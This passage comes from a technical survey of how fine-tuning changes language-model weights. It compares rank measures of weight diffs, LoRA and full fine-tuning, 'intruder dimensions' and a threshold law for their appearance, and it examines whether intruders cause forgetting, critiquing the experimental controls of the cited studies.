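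The threshold count also depends heavily on the cutoff. When Altaf raised the cutoff from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value, the count fell from 0.973 to 0.787 for the diff but only from 0.996 to 0.964 for noise, so the gap between them grew from 2% to 18%.

Other papers set the cutoff differently. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025), which measures full updates of Llama-2-7B, uses ten times the default cutoff of a standard PyTorch function. That default is the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times the precision of the number format. The factor of ten keeps rounding errors in computing the diff from being counted as directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in 32-bit numbers, the cutoff is about 0.5% of the largest singular value. Mukherjee and colleagues also use a count of this kind to get the near-full ranks they report for RL updates.

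### Harder comparisons than noise

Any trained matrix differs from random numbers, so the pretrained weights are a more demanding reference than noise. The last column of the table gives their values. Their stable rank is 0.178, which is well below that of noise but almost twice that of the SFT diff, so the change is more concentrated than the matrix it modifies. The threshold count doesn't show this difference, because it is nearly the same for the weights (0.976) and the diff (0.973).

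This result holds on average, but not for every type of matrix or every model. In the MLP matrices that map back to the layer's output, the diff and the pretrained weights have nearly equal stable ranks, 0.139 and 0.135. In SmolLM2-360M, another small model, the SFT diff is more concentrated than the pretrained weights in every type of matrix, with an average stable rank of 0.025, compared with 0.140 for the weights.

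Altaf accidentally compared two unrelated models while studying OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. Altaf subtracted the main release of the base model from the SFT version, whose true parent was a checkpoint published separately. The two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of zero, so they did not share a starting point. Their difference still had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the real SFT update, where noise would give 0.336. A spectrum with a few strong directions therefore does not prove that one model descends from the other.

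Altaf then measured thirteen pairs of released models with up to eight billion parameters. The pairs include base models with their instruction-following versions, the stages of OLMo 2's training, and models specialised in code or mathematics. The table shows five of the pairs, with ranks again given as fractions of full rank.

| Change | Size of diff relative to original weights | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise |
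|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 0.990 | 0.280 | 0.434 |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 0.980 | 0.082 | 0.373 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to mathematics model | 156% | 0.990 | 0.200 | 0.432 |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.939 | 0.080 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 0.908 | 0.012 | 0.336 |

In every pair, the threshold count is between 91% and 99% of full rank, while the stable rank is 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The most extreme values come from the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2, whose diffs are so small that many of their weak directions may come from rounding. At the other end, Alibaba's instruct version of Qwen2.5-0.5B has a stable rank of 0.280, almost three times that of Altaf's SFT run on the same base model, and the paper does not explain the difference.

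Another way to use the baseline is to count the singular values that exceed the largest one in a random matrix of the same shape and energy. Among the thirteen pairs, this count ranges from 22 per matrix for Qwen2.5-0.5B's instruct version to 243 for Qwen3-8B. It is closer than the threshold count to what people usually mean by the number of directions an update uses. Directions with smaller singular values could still matter, because the comparison measures only strength.

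### High rank without much learning

Studies of new fine-tuning methods also report ranks for full updates, usually to argue that LoRA is too restrictive. *BoHA* (Yu, Hu and Min, 2026) compares several methods on Llama-3.2-3B and reports the effective rank of each method's weight changes and its accuracy on eight common-sense tests.

| Method | Trained parameters | Effective rank | Average accuracy |
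|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 3.21 billion | 2,130 | 84.48% |
| BoHA | 48.6 million | 2,083 | 84.49% |
| HiRA | 48.6 million | 1,982 | 83.67% |
| ABBA | 48.6 million | about 164 | 84.13% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 48.6 million | at most 32 | 81.20% |

The paper doesn't give the effective rank of random matrices for comparison, but we can estimate it from the model's matrix shapes. It would be about 2,230, averaged equally over the seven types of matrix. If the reported 2,130 is the same kind of average, the full update's effective rank is only about 5% below that of noise. As with the SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effective rank of a full update mostly reflects the size of the matrices.

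BoHA and HiRA come close to full fine-tuning's effective rank with 66 times fewer trained parameters because much of the variety in their diffs' directions comes from the pretrained matrix rather than from training. Both multiply each entry of that matrix by a learned factor. In HiRA the factors form a single low-rank matrix, while BoHA learns a separate low-rank matrix for each block. ABBA instead multiplies two learned low-rank matrices entry by entry. Its effective rank is about a thirteenth of full fine-tuning's, yet its score is within half a point of full fine-tuning's. LoRA scores lowest, so some extra rank may help, but the table shows no clear benefit from increasing effective rank between 164 and 2,130.

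*HYPERADAPT* (Gurung and Campbell, 2025) takes this further with a method that only rescales the rows and columns of the pretrained matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it trains 8,192 numbers, as many as a rank-1 LoRA. In Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting diffs had nearly full rank in most types of matrix. The model averaged 85.5% on common-sense tests with this method, compared with 84.6% with a rank-1 LoRA and 86.8% with a larger LoRA that trained about 34 times as many numbers. The larger LoRA scored higher than the rescaling method even though its diffs had far lower rank.

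Gurung and Campbell count every singular value of at least 0.01, regardless of how large the largest one is. Scaling the whole diff therefore changes this count, but not the five measures above. The RL diffs that Cai and colleagues cut to one direction had an average size of about 0.01, and no singular value can exceed the size of its matrix. A typical diff of this size would have a rank of zero or one by this count, even if its energy were spread evenly over thousands of directions.

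*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) uses the spread of energy in full updates to explain why LoRA struggles to learn multi-step procedures. In a three-billion-parameter model trained on travel procedures, the 128 strongest directions of each matrix's update held 42.5% of its energy on average, and only 27% to 30% in the MLP matrices. The paper also reports a mean "effective rank" of 888 over 252 matrices, though that term has several definitions. It infers that even the best possible LoRA of rank 128, the highest rank tested, would approximate less than half of what full fine-tuning achieves in each matrix.

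No matrix of rank 128 can come closer to the diff than the diff's 128 strongest directions do, but closeness to the diff doesn't determine how well the model performs. In Cai and colleagues' truncation tests, one strengthened direction with less than 4% of the energy was enough for an RL model, while an SFT model lost more than half its accuracy without its weakest directions. A LoRA also doesn't have to approximate the full update, because it can reach a different solution.

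### Does the measured rank predict the LoRA rank that works?

If the rank of a full fine-tuning update measured how much capacity a task needs, developers could fine-tune a model once and use the update's rank to choose a LoRA rank. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) tested whether it does, in a setting where they controlled everything the model knew.

They trained a language model with 31 million parameters from scratch on artificial facts. Each of 120,000 invented subjects had six relationships, and each relationship linked it to one of 400 possible objects, much as a person has a birthplace and an employer. The trained model gave the right object 95% of the time. They then fine-tuned it to make one of four changes:

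- give one fact a new object
- give ten facts that shared an object the same new object
- give ten facts with different objects ten different new ones
- "forget" a whole relationship by giving every subject the same object for it

They made each change with both full fine-tuning and LoRAs of rank 32 to 128, mixing in unchanged facts so that the model would keep them. For the full updates, they counted how many of a possible 256 directions held 95% of the energy.

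Changing one fact took fewer than 40 directions. A random 256 by 256 matrix would need about 156, so this update was low-rank. A LoRA of rank 32 made the same edit, so the measured rank looks like a good guide so far.

The full updates for the larger edits all had measured ranks much higher than one, even when the edit gave ten facts the same new object. A LoRA of rank 32 was still enough for that edit, while giving ten facts different new objects required rank 64. Forgetting a relationship worked best with a LoRA of rank 128 or full fine-tuning, but even then it damaged the model's other knowledge.

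Training only some of the model's six layers produced a sharper mismatch. For the larger edits, full fine-tuning of fewer layers lowered the measured rank of the diffs, in some cases by a factor of ten, and often still made the edit. But LoRA needed more directions when it covered fewer layers. A LoRA of rank 32 generally had to cover several layers to succeed, while one of rank 64 or above could succeed with a single layer.

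Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that the measured dimension of a full update is not a helpful guide to choosing a LoRA's rank, and that updates of very different dimensions can make the same edit. They suggest that when full fine-tuning can update more layers, the change spreads out and may slightly overfit the other facts in the training mix. If so, some directions in a full update reflect how much freedom training had and are unnecessary for the edit.

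## How do LoRA and full fine-tuning differ when they score the same?

In Iofinova and Alistarh's experiments, LoRA and full fine-tuning made the same edits with weight changes of very different rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the whole fine-tuned matrix, W, with the pretrained matrix, W₀. They found that LoRA often gives W strong directions that resemble none of the directions in W₀, while full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the existing ones. They call the new directions intruder dimensions and link them to forgetting, the loss of abilities outside the fine-tuning data.

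### How to count intruders

Let x₁, x₂, … be the singular vectors of W₀, and let y be a singular vector of W. All of them have length one, so the cosine similarity of y and any xᵢ is just their dot product. The vector y is an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε,

where ε is a threshold between 0 and 1. Only the size of the cosine matters, because the SVD leaves the sign of each singular vector arbitrary. The count for a whole model takes five steps:

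1. Compute the SVD of W₀ and of W.
2. Take the k output directions of W with the largest singular values.
3. Compare each of them with every output direction of W₀ and note the largest cosine.
4. Count the direction as an intruder if that cosine is below ε.
5. Do this for every weight matrix and add up the counts.

Shuttleworth and colleagues check the top k singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix, usually with k = 10. A vector counts as an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every pre-trained singular vector is below ε, and they report counts for a range of ε values.

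A vector y can be unlike every output direction of W₀, even though those directions form a complete basis and y must be some combination of them. Its squared cosines with them only have to sum to one, so in a large space each cosine can be tiny. An equal mix of 4,096 orthogonal directions has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them. A direction drawn at random in that space typically has a largest cosine of about 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore fairly generous, and a vector can count as an intruder while up to a quarter of its squared length lies along one old direction.

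The test also counts as intruders some vectors that contain nothing new. An equal mix of the five strongest old directions has a cosine of only 0.45 with each, so it is an intruder at ε = 0.5. Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) object more broadly in *VeFA* that renumbering a network's hidden units changes these cosines but not what the network computes. They propose calling a vector an intruder if almost none of it lies in the span of W₀'s leading output directions, using enough directions to hold a chosen share of W₀'s energy. Under this definition the mix of five is not an intruder. But reordering the rows of W can also move its directions out of that span, so the definition doesn't fully answer their objection. The objection matters less for fine-tuning, which starts from W₀ and is unlikely to renumber the units.

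### Intruders at equal accuracy

In their main experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model for classifying text, on six tasks, both with full fine-tuning and with LoRAs of rank 1 to 64. On four of the tasks, which cover sentiment, logical entailment, duplicate questions and fact checking, every LoRA came within 1.1 percentage points of full fine-tuning. On the other two, which test common sense, some LoRAs trailed by more than three points.

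LoRAs of rank 16 or below consistently had intruders among their ten strongest directions, while LoRAs of rank 64 had few or none. Full fine-tuning produced almost none until ε reached roughly 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. LoRA also had more intruders further down the spectrum, except that on some tasks full fine-tuning overtook rank-1 LoRA in the weakest fifth of the directions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also examined public versions of two larger models, LLaMA-7B trained for chat and LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics or code. LoRA had intruder dimensions even at rank 256, but a mathematics LoRA of rank 2,048 had none and closely resembled full fine-tuning. These comparisons are harder to interpret than the RoBERTa ones because LoRA didn't always learn the task as well as full fine-tuning did.

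The fully fine-tuned code model was an exception. At higher values of ε, it had some intruders among its top ten directions, though far fewer than the LoRA models. When more of the spectrum was counted, its total at ε = 0.5 was close to theirs. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that code differs more from the pretraining data, so training had to make larger changes. The learning rate is another possible cause, because the full code run used a rate five times that of the full mathematics run.

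Repeating the RoBERTa entailment experiment with five random seeds barely changed the counts. Training on more of the data gave a rank-8 LoRA more intruders but made little difference at rank 1. Four LoRA variants also had them:

- AdaLoRA, which distributes rank unevenly across the matrices
- LoRA+, which gives A and B different learning rates
- PiSSA, which starts A and B from the strongest singular vectors of W₀
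- VeRA, which trains only scaling factors around fixed random matrices

PiSSA had many, and LoRA+ had about as many as ordinary rank-1 LoRA. Each variant ran with its default settings, so these results do not rank the methods. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) shows that different LoRA methods work best in different ranges of learning rates, so a comparison at default settings can favour one method by accident.

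The effective rank of the diff does not predict the number of intruders. On the entailment task, full fine-tuning and rank-64 LoRA both produced few intruders, even though the full fine-tuning diffs had effective ranks above 400 and those of a rank-64 LoRA cannot exceed 64. Even with a rank-768 LoRA, which places no limit on the rank of a 768 by 768 matrix, the diffs had an average effective rank of only about 300.

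### Why a concentrated change creates a new direction

Shuttleworth and colleagues give an example in which they add λvvᵀ to W₀, where v is a random direction and λ is larger than any singular value of W₀. The strongest direction of the new matrix lies close to v, because v resembles none of the old directions and the addition is stronger than all of them. If λ is very small, the old directions tilt slightly and no new direction appears near the top of the spectrum.

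Training a LoRA leads to similar conditions. If G is the gradient for a weight matrix, the first step of plain gradient descent changes the matrix by −ηG in full fine-tuning, where η is the learning rate. In LoRA the first step is

ΔW = −η(α/r)²GA₀ᵀA₀,

where A₀ is the random starting value of A. The change can only respond to the r random input directions in A₀. Later, A and B can both strengthen the same direction, and their product multiplies the two increases. To test the effect of the product, Shuttleworth and colleagues gave A equal singular values, froze it and trained only B. The number of strong intruders fell sharply.

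They also found that an intruder's singular value grew as training continued. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, use the singular values of W₀ to derive how strong a change must be before an intruder appears.

Consider adding one term, θuvᵀ, to an n by n matrix W₀ with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ. An exact equation gives the singular values of the sum, but it depends on how u and v overlap with every old singular vector. Xie and Alanwar simplify it by assuming that u and v point in random directions relative to the old ones. Each squared overlap is then about 1/n, and the products of overlaps have random signs and average out to zero. What remains is

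1/θ = φ(λ), where φ(λ) = (1/n) Σ λ / (λ² − σᵢ²).

Here λ is a new singular value above all the old ones. In that region φ falls steadily as λ grows, so its highest value is at the lower end, at a point z₀ just above σ₁. If θ is small, 1/θ is higher than φ ever gets there, and the equation has no solution. A new singular value appears above the old ones only when θ exceeds

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀).

For a non-square matrix, where c is the shorter side divided by the longer, the condition becomes 1/θ² = φ(λ)[cφ(λ) + (1 − c)/λ].

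For a large square random matrix whose largest singular value is 2, for example, the formula gives a threshold of 1, so an added direction can emerge at half the strength that the simple example required. At θ = 2, the new singular value is 2.5, which is above the old maximum of 2.

For LoRA, the law predicts an intruder once the diff's largest singular value, σ₁(ΔW), exceeds θ̄. Xie and Alanwar express this as s* = θ̄/σ₁(ΔW), the factor that would scale a finished diff to the threshold. If s* is below 1, the diff has already passed it.

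The formula has no parameters fitted to data, but it requires choosing z₀. If z₀ equals σ₁, the sum is infinite and the threshold is zero, so z₀ must be slightly larger. Raising z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the median matrix of the five standard text generators tested.

### How well the threshold law works

Xie and Alanwar tested the law on 18 LoRAs of rank 16 or 256, trained on seven base models. They multiplied each finished diff by 25 factors spanning a hundredfold range and recorded the smallest factor that produced an intruder, with k = 10 and ε = 0.5. The law's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value in 82.2% of the 9,840 scans.

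That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the matrices in one LoRA tend to have similar thresholds. Assigning every matrix the median measured threshold of its LoRA does slightly better, at 83%, but requires measuring the thresholds first. The simple rule that an intruder appears when the diff's strongest direction exceeds σ₁ achieves 71%, and it orders the matrices slightly better than the law, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.66.

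The law is more useful for finding which matrices have intruders at the strength that training produced. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it correctly identifies which is which about 89% of the time. A version that averages two choices of z₀, one of which ignores isolated large singular values, put 98% of predictions within a factor of two. Xie and Alanwar chose this average after seeing their own results, but it then reached 99.7% on six LoRAs that other developers had trained.

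Real intruders typically appeared at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. Using the measured overlaps instead of assuming random position closed about half of this gap. Considering all the directions in the diff, since any of them may cross first, closed about half of what remained.

They also built artificial diffs of equal size for about 24 matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, varying how concentrated the change was and where it pointed.

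| Shape of the change | Position relative to W₀ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Random | Intruder in every matrix, at the predicted strength |
| 16 equally strong directions | Random | Intruders at about three times that strength |
| One direction or several | Along W₀'s strongest directions | No intruders at any strength |
| One direction | Along W₀'s weaker directions | A new large singular value, but no intruder |

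A change must therefore be strong and also point in a direction that no single singular vector of W₀ already covers. Under the law, a direction becoming strong and a direction becoming new count as the same event. The last row separates them, because a weak direction already in W₀ can become very strong while still matching its old singular vector.

### Learning rate, rank and α

The number of intruders varies greatly with the training settings, even when the method and task stay the same. The table shows Xie and Alanwar's results for LoRAs they trained on mathematics with Mistral-7B, all with α = 2r.

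| Rank | Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0002 | 49% |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 61% |
| 64 | 0.0002 | 66% |
| 128 | 0.0002 | 75% |
| 256 | 0.000025 | 0% |
| 256 | 0.00005 | 3% |
| 256 | 0.0001 | 27% |
| 256 | 0.0002 | 91% |
| 256 | 0.0004 | 93% |
| 256 | 0.0008 | 100% |

Halving the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0001 removed most of the intruders at rank 256, and the model solved 68.8% of 500 school mathematics problems, compared with 64.6% at the higher rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues had also found that higher learning rates gave more intruders but similar accuracy in RoBERTa-base with a rank-8 LoRA. They say that their settings came from earlier papers and common software defaults, and that they also examined models other people had trained. This suggests that intruders are common in practice, but it doesn't show that LoRA must produce them.

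At a fixed learning rate, intruders on Mistral become more common as rank rises, the opposite of the trend in RoBERTa. The two studies set the learning rate differently, so neither trend isolates the effect of rank. On RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues kept α times the learning rate constant. Because they set α = 2r, their rank-64 LoRA trained at 1/64 the learning rate of their rank-1 LoRA. On Mistral, Xie and Alanwar used one learning rate for every rank. Thinking Machines found that the factor 1/r in LoRA's formula makes the best learning rate nearly independent of rank, but setting α = 2r cancels that factor. The diff's strongest direction on Mistral therefore grew from 0.72 times the median threshold at the lowest rank to 1.14 times at the highest.

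The effect of α is just as hard to separate from that of the learning rate. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed α at 8, even their high-rank LoRAs had many intruders, even though at rank 64 this multiplies BA by 0.125 instead of 2. If they kept the product of α and learning rate the same, the learning rate at rank 64 was 16 times higher than with a multiplier of 2, which could explain the increase. Xie and Alanwar held the learning rate fixed and made the multiplier eight times larger in a rank-64 LoRA on Mistral, and the share of matrices with intruders rose from 66% to 96%.

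The base model matters too. With the same recipe at rank 256, the share was 0% for OLMo-2, between 8% and 17% for Qwen and Llama, and 91% for Mistral. A comparison on OLMo-2 alone would have shown no intruders to distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning.

The training objective may also shift a LoRA towards or away from the threshold. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 LoRAs on eight Llama and Qwen models and tracked how evenly the diff's energy was spread over its 16 directions. RL concentrated the energy at every learning rate they tried, while SFT spread it more evenly at moderate rates. They traced the difference to a step in RL that subtracts a prompt's average reward from each answer's reward. For a diff of a given size, concentrating the energy strengthens the strongest direction,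 which brings it closer to the threshold. However, RL usually runs at lower learning rates, which has the opposite effect, and they did not count intruders.

### Would full fine-tuning of the same size create intruders?

Full fine-tuning can create intruders. In *Beyond LoRA*, Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026) compared it with LoRA and several variants on text and images. Full fine-tuning produced some of the fewest intruders in RoBERTa-base, which they trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, but some of the most in ViT-Base, an image classifier, on both datasets they tried. Its learning rate was 30 times higher for the image model than for the text model, but the models and data also differed, so the comparison cannot show that the learning rate was responsible.

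Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data as their LoRAs and found intruders in 0.5% and 0% of matrices. The diffs used about 385 and 345 directions, measured by participation ratio. The strongest part of each diff outside W₀'s leading directions was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to reach the threshold. Xie and Alanwar conclude that full fine-tuning avoids intruders because it spreads its change over many directions, while LoRA concentrates comparable energy in a few.

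Spreading alone does not explain a gap that large. If a full diff has a participation ratio of 385 and the same energy as a rank-1 LoRA exactly at the threshold, its strongest direction must have at least 1/√385, or about 5%, of the threshold strength. The measured figure for Qwen was 0.5%. Either the full diff's strongest direction lay mostly along W₀'s leading directions, which the measurement leaves out, or the diff was much smaller overall than such a LoRA, or both.

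Xie and Alanwar did not train or rescale a full diff to match the size of a LoRA diff, and the two sizes can differ a lot. In one RL comparison in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA changed the weights by about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning did. In the artificial diffs, where size was equal, spreading the change over 16 random directions delayed intruders but did not prevent them. The law therefore predicts that a full diff would usually have no intruders at the size where a low-rank LoRA first gets them, but would get them if it grew large enough. In Altaf's SFT run, the strongest direction had about a fifth of the diff's total size. A diff of that shape would have to be about five times as large as a rank-1 LoRA diff for their strongest directions to be equal. One could test the prediction directly by multiplying real full diffs by increasing factors and counting intruders at each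 step, as Xie and Alanwar did for LoRA.

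## Do intruder dimensions cause forgetting?

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found this in Llama-2-7B, where LoRA also learned less, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found it in RoBERTa-base models that had learned their tasks equally well. But Shuttleworth and colleagues also conclude that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, and these are far more common in LoRA models. The two findings can both hold because LoRA's advantage depends on the training settings, as a sweep over learning rates shows.

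### Forgetting rises with the number of intruders

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRAs on the entailment task MNLI, varying only the learning rate. To measure forgetting, they hid words in a sample of RoBERTa's pretraining text and recorded how badly the fine-tuned model predicted them. Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting at similar accuracy. At high rates, the LoRA models forgot more than a fully fine-tuned model, but they trained that model at only one learning rate, so the experiment does not show which method forgets more when both use high rates.

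Across the saved stages of these RoBERTa runs, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971, compared with 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B models trained on mathematics or code. The number of intruders had no significant correlation with accuracy on the trained task for either model (−0.34 and −0.32), so Shuttleworth and colleagues infer that good performance does not require intruders. However, their p-values correspond to about 15 saved stages for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2-7B, too few to rule out a moderate correlation with accuracy.

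Longer training and higher learning rates also make the whole weight diff larger. A larger diff could produce both more intruders and more forgetting, even if the intruders did no special harm.

### Weakening the strongest intruder

To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues edited finished models without training them further. In each matrix that had an intruder, they changed the strongest one:

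W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Here σ, u and v are the intruder's singular value, output direction and input direction in the fine-tuned matrix. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table shows some of the results, as percentage changes in forgetting and in accuracy on the trained task. The first five rows are RoBERTa models and the last four are LLaMA2-7B models.

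| Training data | LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 8 | −0.2% | −14.5% | −1.9% | −23.1% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 1 | −0.4% | −28.9% | −4.4% | −35.8% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 8 | +1.3% | −9.7% | −1.0% | −15.3% |
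| MetaMath (mathematics) | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Magicoder (code) | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Magicoder (code) | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

In one of the best results, cutting the intruders to 30% of their strength in the rank-256 mathematics model reduced forgetting by a third, and the model lost only 0.1% of its accuracy. In another, a milder cut at rank 8 on duplicate questions reduced forgetting by a third without lowering accuracy. But the cut to 30% made the rank-16 mathematics model lose 15% of its accuracy. In RoBERTa, making the intruders 50% stronger increased forgetting considerably and left task accuracy about the same.

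Shuttleworth and colleagues describe LoRA's forgetting as "vastly localized" to intruders, but much of the forgetting remained when they nearly removed the intruders. At λ = 0.1, forgetting in the RoBERTa models fell by between 10% and 52%. Some of the remainder may come from weaker intruders, since the edit changes only one intruder per matrix. The edit also doesn't change matrices that have no intruder.

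The edit also changes an intruder's strength without changing the number of intruders, because it multiplies one singular value of W by λ and leaves all the singular vectors as they were. At λ = 0.7, the edited intruder keeps 49% of its energy. Forgetting can therefore drop by a third while the number of intruders stays the same. This complicates the paper's suggestion to choose the model with fewer intruders when two are equally accurate. A model with a few very strong intruders could forget more than one with many weak ones.

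### Are intruders worse than the rest of the update?

For comparison, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down a pretrained direction that was about as strong as the intruder. Forgetting rose sharply, and task accuracy fell more than when they scaled down the intruder. This shows that weakening just any strong direction doesn't reduce forgetting. But the pretrained direction is part of the original model, so weakening it should do harm whether or not intruders are special.

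Undoing almost any part of a fine-tuning update moves the model back towards the original, which should usually reduce forgetting. If the original weights are close to the best ones for the pretraining text, forgetting grows roughly with the square of the update's size. Multiplying the whole update by 0.82 would then remove about a third of the forgetting, because 0.82² is about 0.67. The important question is how much task accuracy the model loses with each way of shrinking the update.

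Two controls would help show whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting. One would shrink an equally large part of the same LoRA update that does not belong to an intruder. The other would shrink the whole update evenly until forgetting falls by as much as it does when the intruders are shrunk, then compare accuracy. Shuttleworth and colleagues report neither. Their rank-1 results can't replace these controls, because a rank-1 update has only one direction in each matrix, so weakening the intruder is much like weakening the whole update in that matrix.

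Wang and colleagues come closer by editing only the update. They removed the part of each LoRA update that lay outside W₀'s leading output directions, which often recovered some of the accuracy lost on tasks other than the trained one. However, the removal also made the updates smaller, and they did not compare it with an equally large reduction elsewhere.

They also propose VeFA, a fine-tuning method that keeps updates within those leading directions by learning one scaling factor for each input to a matrix. They trained an image classifier on each of seven datasets, with 16 examples per class, and tested it on the others. On average, LoRA lowered accuracy on the other datasets by about 4.5 points, while VeFA lowered it by 0.1 points and was slightly more accurate than LoRA on the datasets used for training. This supports the idea that staying within the leading directions reduces forgetting,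 but VeFA also trained only a quarter as many parameters as LoRA, and its updates may simply have been smaller.

### Matching the size of the change

Xie and Alanwar controlled for size in a different way. They strengthened only some of the matrices in a finished LoRA, either those above the intruder threshold according to their law or those below it. The total change, measured as the square root of its energy, was the same in both cases. They then measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction loss, so higher values are worse.

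In a rank-256 LoRA for Mistral-7B, strengthening the matrices above the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while strengthening those below it raised perplexity to 39. Xie and Alanwar describe this as a 240-fold difference, which is the ratio of the two final perplexities. Measured in loss, the first increase was about 3.6 times the second.

The two groups of matrices also differed greatly in size. A LoRA for Mistral changes 224 matrices, and 221 of them were above the threshold at the strength tested, so the other three received as much added change as those 221 combined. Qwen2.5-7B gives a more balanced comparison, with 143 matrices above the threshold and 53 below. Perplexity rose by 4.20 for the upper group and 2.69 for the lower, a ratio of 1.56. On Llama-3.1-8B the ratio was about 1.5. Xie and Alanwar consider these ratios conservative, because matching the size of the change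 pushed some matrices in the lower group past their own thresholds.

This experiment compares different matrices rather than different parts of one update, so it does not provide the missing control. The matrices above the threshold may be more important to the model, or their updates may be larger relative to their original weights. Xie and Alanwar's artificial diffs would suit a stricter test because they were equal in size but differed in shape and position. Xie and Alanwar report which of those diffs produced intruders, but not how much each one made the model forget.

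They also multiplied the weight changes of 16 finished LoRAs by increasing factors to see when forgetting began. For each LoRA, they recorded the factor at which half of its matrices had an intruder dimension and the factor at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value. The second factor was 0.8 to 2.3 times the first, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.86. Some correlation would arise in any case, because a LoRA with a larger weight change needs a smaller factor to reach both points. In a second batch of models, perplexity sometimes rose much earlier, at half the intruder factor for SmolLM2-1.7B and about a quarter of it for a rank-16 LoRA on Gemma-2-9B. Substantial forgetting can therefore begin while most matrices still have no intruder.

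### Shrinking everything

The threshold law can also be used to limit forgetting. Before training, Xie and Alanwar lower α in each matrix where they expect the diff's strongest direction to exceed 70% of the threshold. This requires the SVD of the original weights and one calibration number from an earlier run. With the rank-256 LoRA on Mistral, lowering α this way made the increase in perplexity 62% smaller (1.77 instead of 4.71), and the model also predicted the mathematics text it was trained on slightly better.

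Lowering α by the same factor in every matrix worked equally well, within noise. Halving the learning rate worked better, reducing the rise in perplexity to 1.12 without lowering mathematics accuracy. These results show that the original LoRA training was too strong for Mistral, but not that the benefit came from protecting particular matrices or removing intruders. That explanation remains possible, because weaker training also produces fewer and weaker intruders. On Qwen, where few matrices had intruders, the rule left forgetting almost unchanged.

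In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025), Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues also compare treating all directions alike with protecting some of them. They trained rank-16 LoRAs on school mathematics problems with Llama-3.2-3B and measured forgetting by the average score on three common-sense and science tests. One version penalised movement away from the starting values equally for all the weights in A and B. Their method, LaLoRA, uses a little data similar to the old tasks to estimate how much each LoRA weight affects performance on them, then penalises changes to the important weights more heavily.

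| Training | Score on old tasks | Score on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Mild even penalty | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Strong even penalty | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Mild LaLoRA penalty | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Strong LaLoRA penalty | 64.9% | 24.0% |

The mild even penalty recovered 2.4 points on the old tasks without lowering the mathematics score, nearly as much as the mild version of LaLoRA recovered. The choice of which directions to penalize mattered more when the penalty was strong. LaLoRA then recovered 4.0 points and lost 0.8 in mathematics, while the even penalty recovered 4.8 and lost 6.4. So some changes do more harm than others, and they can be found without looking for intruders. However, the mathematics scores varied by several points between random seeds for some settings, and LaLoRA's data came from the same three benchmarks that measured forgetting, which may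 have helped it.

### Learning six tasks in a row

Intruders could matter more when a developer fine-tunes the same model repeatedly. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, starting with entailment and ending with fact checking. After each task, they added the LoRA update to the weights and began a new LoRA. Before testing the model on a task, they retrained only the classification head, the final layer that turns the model's internal state into a label. A lower score on an earlier task therefore reflects damage to the rest of the network.

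LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task, but every LoRA model then lost its earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost them fastest. Each task added new intruders to the LoRA models, while full fine-tuning kept most of the original singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that accumulated intruders reverse LoRA's usual advantage. They did not weaken the intruders in this experiment, so it shows only a correlation between intruders and forgetting. The lower ranks also trained at higher learning rates, which could explain why they forgot most.

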